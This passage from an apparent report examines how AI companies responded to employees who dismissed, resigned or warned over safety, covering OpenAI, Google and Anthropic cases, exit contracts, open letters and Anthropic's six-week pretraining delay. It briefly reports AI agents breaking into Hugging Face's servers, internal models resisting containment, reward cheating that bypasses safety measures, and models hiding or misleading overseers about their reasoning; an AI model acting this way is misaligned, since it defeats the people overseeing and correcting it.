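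OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive whose job included safety policy, in January 2026. She had warned internally that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Journal reported the dismissal in February (Tech Brew, 2026).

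OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male co-worker because of his sex. She called this "absolutely false", according to KFGO, a radio station. OpenAI told the Journal that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. The charge doesn't involve disclosing information or adult mode, so it is easier to separate from her concern than an accusation of leaking would be. An investigator could ask whether the co-worker complained before or after she objected to the product, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints about other executives.

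A company can also dissolve a team without accusing anyone, which leaves critics no personal charge to dispute. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a recurring sequence in which executives lose interest in a safety or ethics team, some members speak out, and the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation, announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The week Beiermeister's dismissal became public, news also broke that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, whose leader said that its research was "wrapping up". Such a reorganisation may be entirely sensible.

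### Google, 2020 to 2022

Google parted with three AI researchers in less than two years. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias and environmental impact. In November 2020 managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who had objected, set conditions for staying, and sent colleagues an email criticising the company's treatment of women and minorities. In December Google said it was accepting her resignation and called parts of the email inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

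Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, also criticised the paper's content, telling staff that it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Thousands of employees and outside supporters signed a protest letter, and chief executive Sundar Pichai apologised that the episode had led some staff to doubt their place at the company. The paper came out in March 2021, and Gebru founded an independent research institute later that year.

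Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and used a script to search her own work emails for evidence of discrimination. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying that she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She was collecting the files to document her complaint, so the alleged breach was almost the same act as raising the concern. Employers have a legitimate interest in stopping staff from copying colleagues' data, but a rule against taking documents also stops employees from keeping evidence that a regulator or court would ask for. Mitchell later joined Hugging Face.

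Blake Lemoine is the most useful comparison because hardly anyone disputes that he broke a confidentiality rule. Lemoine, a Google engineer, came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He worried more about the system's welfare than about danger to people. He raised his concern with managers, who rejected it, and then took it outside the company. In June 2022 Google put him on leave, the Washington Post reported his story, and he published a transcript of conversations with the chatbot. He answered the charge that he had exposed company property by saying he had shared a conversation he'd had with a co-worker, by which he meant LaMDA.

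Google dismissed Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had publicly claimed that its LaMDA chatbot was sentient, in July 2022 for persistently violating its employment and data security policies. It also said it had reviewed his claims and found them wholly unfounded, and most AI researchers agreed that LaMDA was not sentient. His case shows that a charge of mishandling information can be accurate, and that an employer can answer a concern while disciplining the person who raised it. OpenAI has not said enough about either the charges or the concerns for outsiders to judge its 2026 dismissals.

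### How much the stated grounds prove

The companies publicly cited information handling in six of the eight cases and conduct in the other two. Beiermeister's case concerned her treatment of a co-worker, and Gebru's concerned an email and a resignation she denies offering. No company said publicly that it had removed someone for raising a safety concern. The two partial exceptions are Aschenbrenner's account of what OpenAI told him privately and Google's objections to Gebru's paper.

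The fact that employers cited a leak eight times is weak evidence that the leaks were a pretext. An honest employer that dismissed someone for a leak would say so, and a dishonest one that wanted to silence a critic would probably say the same, since admitting the real motive would invite a lawsuit and a scandal. The cases are also a skewed sample, because most of the same companies' dismissals for ordinary leaks never became news.

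Safety researchers are also unusually exposed to this sort of charge, because they have access to a company's most sensitive results and often have to discuss their work with outside experts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety researcher has 50 conversations a year with outsiders about unreleased models and an engineer on the billing system has one. If each conversation carries the same small chance of breaking a rule, the researcher will break about 50 times as many rules. Some of these will be real violations by people with real concerns. As the earlier Bayes example showed, a dismissal is weaker evidence of the company's motive when critics often break rules for other reasons.

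The companies' distinction between a person's concerns and how that person handled information can also hide why a company acted against them. Balesni says that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". If that is accurate, OpenAI could truthfully say that it did not punish him for his opinions, even though it punished him for acting on them. A rule that lets staff hold any view but restricts whom they may consult will mainly affect people who think the company's own checks are not good enough.

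These cases give mixed support to the earlier predictions about AI companies. OpenAI dismissed the three soon after releasing a major model and while planning a very large stock market flotation, which fits the prediction that companies respond more harshly around launches and funding rounds. The prediction that they treat people who are hard to replace more gently has less support. A guard walked Korbak to the door even though he was the technical contact for the most important outside investigation OpenAI had ever allowed.

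### Evidence that would separate pretext from misconduct

As in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the best test of the charge is how OpenAI treated others who did the same things. Suppose OpenAI checked 50 phones, found disappearing messages to outside researchers on 20, and dismissed only three people. The charge would look sound if those three alone had passed on model designs. It would look like a pretext if the other 17 had shared just as much but, unlike the three, had never argued with management about monitoring.

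OpenAI could produce the policies it says were clear and show whether it gave them to staff before the alleged violations. It could also explain how the investigation began. The investigation would be ordinary security work if it started with the leak to The Information and examined everyone who knew the secret. It would be much more suspicious if it started with the three researchers' names soon after they had objected to something.

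It would also help outsiders to know who made the decision. A manager whose project had suffered from a researcher's criticism has a motive to retaliate that an uninvolved security officer lacks. The severity of the penalty matters too. If Wang's account is true, the accident was minor and she reported it herself, and most employers would just fix the mailbox. If OpenAI dismissed her mainly for something else, she has not learned what it was.

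OpenAI has fair reasons not to publish everything, since the details might reveal model designs and employers normally keep personnel matters private. Neither reason explains why it could not give the researchers a written account of the charges. The researchers already know the secrets they worked on, and Balesni has publicly invited the company to write to them with specific concerns. Lawyers often advise employers to put as little as possible in writing, so OpenAI's silence doesn't prove that the charges are a pretext, but the researchers cannot answer the accusation without knowing the details.

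Some of this evidence lies outside OpenAI's control. METR knows what Korbak sent it, and Greenblatt knows what the three told him, even if the messages are gone. A lawsuit, such as the one Devin Kim filed against xAI in June 2026, can force an employer to hand over emails and personnel files, unless the parties settle or go to private arbitration first. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the researchers addressed their letter to, could hire an independent investigator much sooner. Wang's claim would be the quickest to check, because the IT department should have a record of her request and the mail server should show how many minutes after opening the message she reported it.

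## Case reports from AI companies: staff who resigned and spoke

A company can't dismiss an insider who has already resigned, so it has to choose among milder responses unless a contract still binds the person. Anthropic faced this choice on 8 September 2026, when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced on X that he had resigned that day. He wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

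### Coxon's posts and his colleagues' replies

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his account, Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He also wrote that executives "express fear privately" while choosing careful words for the press, and that making AI safe might require a temporary ban on improving models (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post).

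Coxon's concern was about the industry in general, with no particular incident for an investigator to examine. He said in Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried about what would happen later because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

Coxon gave up equity in Anthropic to speak out. The company's staff must stay six months before any of their equity vests, or becomes theirs to keep, and he told Axios that he had left after four. Some critics say he was there for six weeks. He still owns equity in OpenAI, so damage to Anthropic could in theory benefit him, but he criticized OpenAI at least as harshly.

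The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. A similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views. paddo credits the difference to Coxon's colleagues, who publicly agreed with him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, puts more weight on timing, since public opinion had turned against data centres that year. He also points to "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more people hear it, whether or not it is true. Because the colleagues had replied by the next morning, it is not possible to tell from the view counts which explanation is right. The higher count also does not make Coxon any more likely to be right than Leike was.

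The replies are better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to get one, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

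The 10% figure got most of the attention, though it is a personal estimate and not an unusual one. Nolan notes that the typical respondent in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers also gave 10% when asked about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan was more informative, because producing such a plan is close to being his job.

Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said he was writing in a personal capacity. He wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that existing methods could "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but could not be trusted to align them. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

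Hubinger and Marks confirmed what Coxon had said about the beliefs of people inside the companies. In the posts that reporters quoted, neither repeated his charge that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, and Hubinger came close to denying it. What they wrote is consistent with the view that Anthropic was doing the best it could in a bad situation.

### What Anthropic said

Anthropic said very little for the first few days. It did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, and The Next Web found no corporate response to the resignation on 9 September. According to paddo, Anthropic told CBS that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry. Three news outlets asked OpenAI for comment and got none.

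The chief executive, Amodei, went much further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI models more capable. He argued this because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, but limits on the pace of progress would need agreement among companies and then among governments. The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised evaluators the same access.

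Amodei and Coxon agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon objected to private companies making such decisions at all. Amodei wanted governments involved, but Anthropic would keep setting its own pace until they acted. Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that this left the industry policing itself, and noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public.

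Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing", according to paddo. That was fair to the CNN remark at the time, but it looks too harsh now. A METR employee received the promised access in October. On 30 November, Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews that essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

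It is unclear how much of this Coxon caused. More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic's co-founders, had already signed a letter in July asking for ways to pace AI development. A three-step plan of that length probably took more than four days to prepare. Coxon's posts may have led to the essay being published sooner, and they certainly increased its audience.

Anthropic's agreement fits the prediction that AI companies will endorse general warnings. It came only weeks before a planned share listing, when a company should in theory be most defensive, but the listing may have made denial harder. Nolan points out that both companies had to disclose their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones. A company about to disclose such risks cannot easily dismiss a former researcher for warning about them.

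### Coxon's testimony in New York

Rozen reported for Reuters that the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings by AI staff and drew in members who seldom take part in the debate. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes one House Democrat as wanting to "act with urgency". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and had apparently already been drafting it.

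On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", possibly ending in extinction, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). He also said the companies ran on a startup mindset of moving fast and fixing things later, a sharper criticism of their conduct than he had made to Axios a month before.

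Former insiders had testified about AI before, including Saunders and Margaret Mitchell at a US Senate hearing in September 2024 (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). In New York, current staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also testified the same day. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had responded to a subpoena but would probably send nobody.

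The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the company representatives to give a number for the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was "remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best". That seems unfair, since Dwyer also proposed a stricter test than a percentage. She said companies should not train models unless they could make "an extremely strong case" that they could keep them under human control. If Marks is right about the state of the research, that case will be hard to make. Nobody is reported to have asked Dwyer whether OpenAI had made that case for the model it was then training.

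At the time of the hearing, the council was considering bills to make companies disclose information about their AI tools, require third-party approval of AI systems in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of fines. Coxon's testimony added to the support for such measures, but they were still proposals, a modest result for so much attention. At the federal level, the main result in those weeks was the White House accord, which is voluntary and leaves the companies largely to police themselves.

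### OpenAI's exit contracts

Coxon could speak freely on the day he left, but until May 2024 many people leaving OpenAI could not. That month, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed how the company's exit agreements worked. OpenAI paid staff partly in equity, which vested over several years. When they left, it sent them a release to sign, which contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date and forbade them to mention that the clause existed. If they refused to sign, OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel equity that had already vested.

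The secrecy term did further damage because outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing about OpenAI was content or had signed the agreement. Journalists and regulators who took silence as a good sign would have been relying on silence the company had paid for.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as its systems became more powerful. He refused to sign the exit agreement, so he was free to say publicly that refusing might cost him most of his family's wealth. Piper's report followed within weeks.

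Altman replied on X the day after Piper's report. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have existed, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, dated April 2023 and signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely. But she also found that staff had pressed departing employees to sign, in some cases within seven days, so people at the company were using the threat even if Altman was unaware of it.

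OpenAI gave way within a week. It released former employees from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had made the same promise to them, and told them it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. But it could still put pressure on critics by excluding them from share sales. Its shares did not trade publicly, so staff could sell only in sales that the company organised. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI would treat current and former employees alike in these sales.

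In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. An SEC rule forbids anyone from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency. According to the complaint, the agreements had no exception for such reports, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive their right to whistleblower awards. The complainants asked the SEC to inspect all the agreements and fine OpenAI for each improper one. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the outcome of such a complaint is hard to trace from outside.

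Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

This is the clearest case of a resignation at an AI company leading to a reform, and it had unusual advantages. The complaint was specific, and Piper had the documents, so nobody had to rely on Kokotajlo's word. The terms also threatened everyone at OpenAI who owned equity, including people with no interest in AI safety. OpenAI competes for researchers and could not leave its whole workforce unsure whether they could keep their pay.

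### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo and others tried to turn that victory into general rules. The open letter that he, Jacob Hilton and colleagues published on 4 June 2024 had thirteen signatories. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked there. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

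1. No agreement may forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no company may retaliate by withholding vested pay.
2. Staff get a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. The company supports open criticism and lets staff raise concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. The company does not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

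An OpenAI spokesperson replied courteously that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and would keep talking to governments and others. The spokesperson also mentioned the company's anonymous hotline but did not accept any of the four requests.

OpenAI had largely met the first request two weeks earlier, when it changed its exit terms. Companies have met the second only in part. The signatories also wanted a way to reach an independent body, but OpenAI's hotline and the anonymous internal channels that California's SB 53 now requires of large developers both send concerns to the company.

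Evidence on the third request is mixed. Hubinger and Marks could hardly have written as they did at a company that forbade open criticism, and two OpenAI safety staff also posted in September 2026 that the companies should slow down. A few weeks later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni over disputed allegations of mishandling information. The three said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

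The fourth is the most demanding for companies, and none has publicly accepted it. Employers can reasonably object that the employee alone would decide when the other channels had "failed". But without a promise of this kind, staff can express alarm publicly without being able to publish the evidence for it. Coxon's posts, for example, contained no test results, and readers had to rely on his colleagues to find out whether he was describing the companies accurately.

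### How companies answered other departures

| Who left | Main concern | The company's public answer | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | He wanted to discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google | Praised his work and restated its commitment to a responsible approach | Thanks |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Altman thanked him and said he was right that much remained to be done; OpenAI dissolved his team and created a safety committee | Thanks, structural change |
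| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | No AI company, nor the world, was ready for AI that matches humans | Said it fully supported his decision; his team disbanded | Thanks, structural change |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI, left November 2024, spoke January 2025 | He was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development | No substantive answer in press reports | Silence |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril", from AI and other crises | Thanked him, but told CNN that he had not been head of safety | Thanks, mild rebuttal |
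| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT would give the company reasons to exploit users | Had already published principles on privacy and on keeping adverts out of answers | Rebuttal in advance |

Companies most often responded by thanking the person who had resigned. The thanks were no doubt often sincere, but they committed the company to nothing. Google had little to rebut because Hinton said it had acted very responsibly. Anthropic's correction about Sharma's job was accurate, since he had led a research team on safeguards, but it addressed only his rank and did not respond to his letter.

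OpenAI's response to Hitzig addressed advertising but not quite her argument about it. She wrote in The New York Times that she expected the first adverts to follow the published principles, but feared that the income would later tempt the company to override them. Quoting the principles does not answer that objection, though an independent body with the power to enforce them might.

The structural changes are harder to interpret. Leike had complained that the Superalignment team, where Aschenbrenner had also worked, struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team's research a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune reported that the team never received it. After Leike left, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups, without resolving his complaint. The new safety committee was more promising. Altman initially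 sat on it, but that September the company made its membership independent of management.

No company in the table called its former employee a liar or threatened to sue. Companies responded much more gently to these people than to the staff they dismissed, partly because those who resigned made so few specific claims. Leike's remark about computing power was one of the few that a company record could have disproved, and OpenAI did not publish that record.

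### What leaving does to a warning

A resignation that costs someone money is good evidence that they mean what they say. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers might quit and denounce their employer, and that half are truly alarmed while the other half mainly want attention. If 40% of the alarmed researchers would leave two months before their equity vests, but only 10% of the others would, then 20 of the 25 who leave early are truly alarmed. Learning that a researcher left early should therefore raise an observer's confidence in their sincerity from 50% to 80%.

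That confidence applies only to their sincerity. A researcher can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief, and Coxon's equity has no bearing on how likely extinction is. What they stood to lose also varied a great deal. Kokotajlo risked pay he had already earned, while Coxon gave up what two more months of work would have secured. Hinton was 75 and had spent a decade at Google, so people listened to him more for his expertise than for any sacrifice.

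Resigning also removes the critic from the company. Leike and Brundage each led a team meant to prepare OpenAI for more powerful systems, and neither team continued after its leader left. Coxon, by contrast, worked on making models more capable, and Anthropic kept Hubinger and Marks, who are better placed to influence its safety work. Hirschman described the problem of an organization's best critics leaving first. AI companies will still face it if only worried employees follow Coxon's call to reconsider their jobs, because the companies will gradually fill with people who worry less.

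In September 2026, some staff spoke out as they resigned and others did so while staying in their jobs. paddo reports that Mowshowitz called this a "preference cascade", in which people reveal a view they already held once they see others doing so. If five researchers share the same private fear, one will speak alone, another will speak if somebody else has, a third needs two others, and so on. One resignation is then enough to get all five to speak, but none will if the first person keeps quiet. Such a cascade would be poor evidence if the later speakers were just copying the first, but Hubinger and Marks were describing their own research and employer, so their replies count as fairly independent testimony.

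Sceptics reply that staff who resign have other motives. Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, less than two weeks after criticising OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared the posts within 15 minutes, so he had clearly planned the launch. paddo compares this to an ordinary press embargo and considers the claims about who funded him weakly supported. Huamani notes another suspicion, that talk of extinction is advertising that makes the products sound all-powerful.

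The advertising theory fits Coxon badly, since he had given up his stake in Anthropic's share price. It might fit employees who still own equity, but "we have no plan" is a strange thing to tell customers. The other motives matter more the more a claim rests on the speaker's word. Nobody needed to trust Kokotajlo once Vox had the contracts. Readers can assess David Robinson's argument for nuclear-level safeguards, which he made after leaving OpenAI in October 2026, whatever they think of him. Motive matters most when a former employee describes private conversations, as Coxon did when he wrote about executives' fears. Colleagues can corroborate such a claim, but those who stayed have salaries and equity to protect, so their silence would have been weak evidence about whether he was right.

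## Case reports from AI companies: critics the company agreed with

Coxon and Anthropic's chief executive both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement about the speed of AI development, six weeks before Coxon resigned from the company. The statement appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The signatories argued that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society may need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

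The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). They included Amodei, several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening.

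### What agreement cost the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement within a day. Anthropic said it supported the petition and that its own research led to a similar conclusion. OpenAI wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools.

The petition did not contradict either company's position. On 4 June, nearly eight weeks earlier, Anthropic had itself called for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The endorsements are therefore poor evidence of how either company treats an employee who contradicts it.

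They also required no action from the companies, since the signatories asked a government to build tools and did not ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause, only the option of one later.

An executive could sign sincerely and still change nothing, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose two rival companies each earn 2 if both race and 3 if both slow down, because a slower race is safer. A company that slows down alone earns 0 while its rival earns 4. Racing earns more whatever the rival does, so both race and earn 2. If a government could verify and enforce a slowdown, each company would earn 3, a gain of 1, whereas a company that slowed down by itself would lose 2.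 An executive with no wish to slow down could also sign, expecting the government to take years to build any means of verification or enforcement, and outsiders could not tell which executive was sincere.

Agreeing with the critics had some downsides for the companies. Anthropic told the public that AI might advance beyond human control less than four months before it sold shares. Both companies will also look foolish if they lobby against pacing tools once someone builds them. But the downside is smaller for a company in the lead, as Karpf says Anthropic was, because a speed limit on every company tends to keep them in the same order.

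The wording also made agreement easier. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, complained that the wording was "softpedaling". The phrase "emerging risks", for example, could refer to models that break out of test environments today or to future machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get so many important people to sign.

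The signatories' comments show that people with quite different views signed the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. A company can therefore endorse the statement without saying which of these views it shares.

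Critics also suspected the signatories of wanting to hype their products or write rules that would shut out competitors. O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer, replies in the blog post *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that every signatory the author knew was sincere. This is useful evidence about the author's colleagues, most of whom gain little from regulation, but weaker evidence about the motives behind a company's press statement.

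### Whether agreement protects staff

Even an endorsement that commits a company to little may make it safer for employees to speak. In the earlier model of the insider's decision, people keep quiet when they expect retaliation to harm them too much, and a chief executive's signature should make them expect less harm. Anthropic could hardly dismiss an engineer for repeating a sentence that Amodei had signed. Hubinger, who also signed in July, spoke far more bluntly in September and kept his job.

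A public list also shows worried employees how many others share their view. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it. This knowledge may have made it easier to start a preference cascade like the one that followed Coxon's posts.

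The evidence that the statement protected anyone is mixed. A copy of the first day's list has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, so almost a quarter withheld their names from a statement that their own leaders had signed. Some may have wanted to avoid online abuse or the attention of a future employer. The list includes each anonymous signatory's employer, so a researcher could check whether people signed by name more often at companies whose chief executive had signed. If they didn't, fear of their current employer probably wasn't the main reason people stayed anonymous.

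Jasmine Wang signed under her own name, and OpenAI dismissed her two months later. No evidence links her signature to the dismissal. Her case does show that an executive's agreement with a general opinion does not protect an employee whom the company accuses of mishandling information.

There is better evidence that the statement prepared the way for later action. By early September both companies had taken steps to pause some training, according to Fortune (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face explains this at least as well as the statement does, since Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause. But Fortune reported on 2 September that when Anthropic described its own changes, it mentioned that senior leaders and many employees had signed the statement, and it promised to say more about pacing within weeks. Amodei's first essay on the subject appeared ten days later. Steven Adler,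 the former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the temporary changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than just ad hoc decisions.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

On November 24, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

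The sources described two technical problems. As models trained by reinforcement learning become more capable, they get better at earning rewards by cheating, which can include bypassing safety measures. The most advanced internal models also sometimes hid their written reasoning from overseers or made it misleading.

Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

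In the replies Mills quoted, neither company disputed the account. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's gave a substantive answer to the proposal that companies use their best models only in-house, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back "even when it costs us" and had already delayed pretraining a model to improve security. OpenAI's reply was much harder to check, because "could slow" would be true even if no release were ever delayed.

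Three-quarters of those who signed a general warning on its first day in July gave their names, while the people who described particular unreleased models in November were anonymous. This difference fits the prediction that AI companies tolerate general warnings better than specific disclosures about their own products, or at least that their staff expect them to. But confidentiality rules would produce the same pattern, because they cover test results and not general fears.

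### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei gave the details of the delay on 30 November. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide, so it postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. A company spokesperson had mentioned the decision six days earlier, so the Axios report cannot have caused it, though the report may have affected how Amodei presented it.

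Along with the delay, Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment, security and monitoring, and had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected that research to recover some of the lost time, "but far from all".

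People who want a slowdown disagreed about how much the six-week pause mattered. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, used its own model of AI progress to estimate that the pause delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought this a slight underestimate, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

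Two or three days is about 5–7% of six weeks. The figure is small largely because Anthropic's staff can continue other research during the delay, running experiments and finding better training methods, and the postponed model then benefits from what they learned.

Amodei was estimating what Anthropic might lose to competitors, while the AI Futures Project was estimating how much longer the world has before dangerous AI arrives. Neither estimate measures progress toward the delay's stated purpose, which was to improve security and alignment before training began. Six weeks could be worthwhile if engineers close a gap through which a foreign government would have stolen the model, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on nearly the same day. They could also be wasted if the hard problems need years, as Lifland believes.

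The 14-day wait may matter more. If Anthropic kept the wait as AI took over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, which by the corresponding estimates would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A company can reasonably ask for a stricter rule than it follows alone, since a law would also bind its rivals, but Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei proposed.

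Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85. The comparison assumes that stopping is possible, but Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

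Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A single day's price change has many possible causes, so the rise doesn't show that the delay did the company no financial harm. But a fall in the share price would have been good evidence of a sacrifice, and there was no fall that day.

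### Google and the Maven protest

Google's retreat from military AI happened long enough ago to show how a concession holds up over time. Under Project Maven, Google supplied software that helped Pentagon analysts pick out objects in drone footage. In spring 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai stating that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. They wanted Google to give up a particular contract, so agreeing with them meant losing business.

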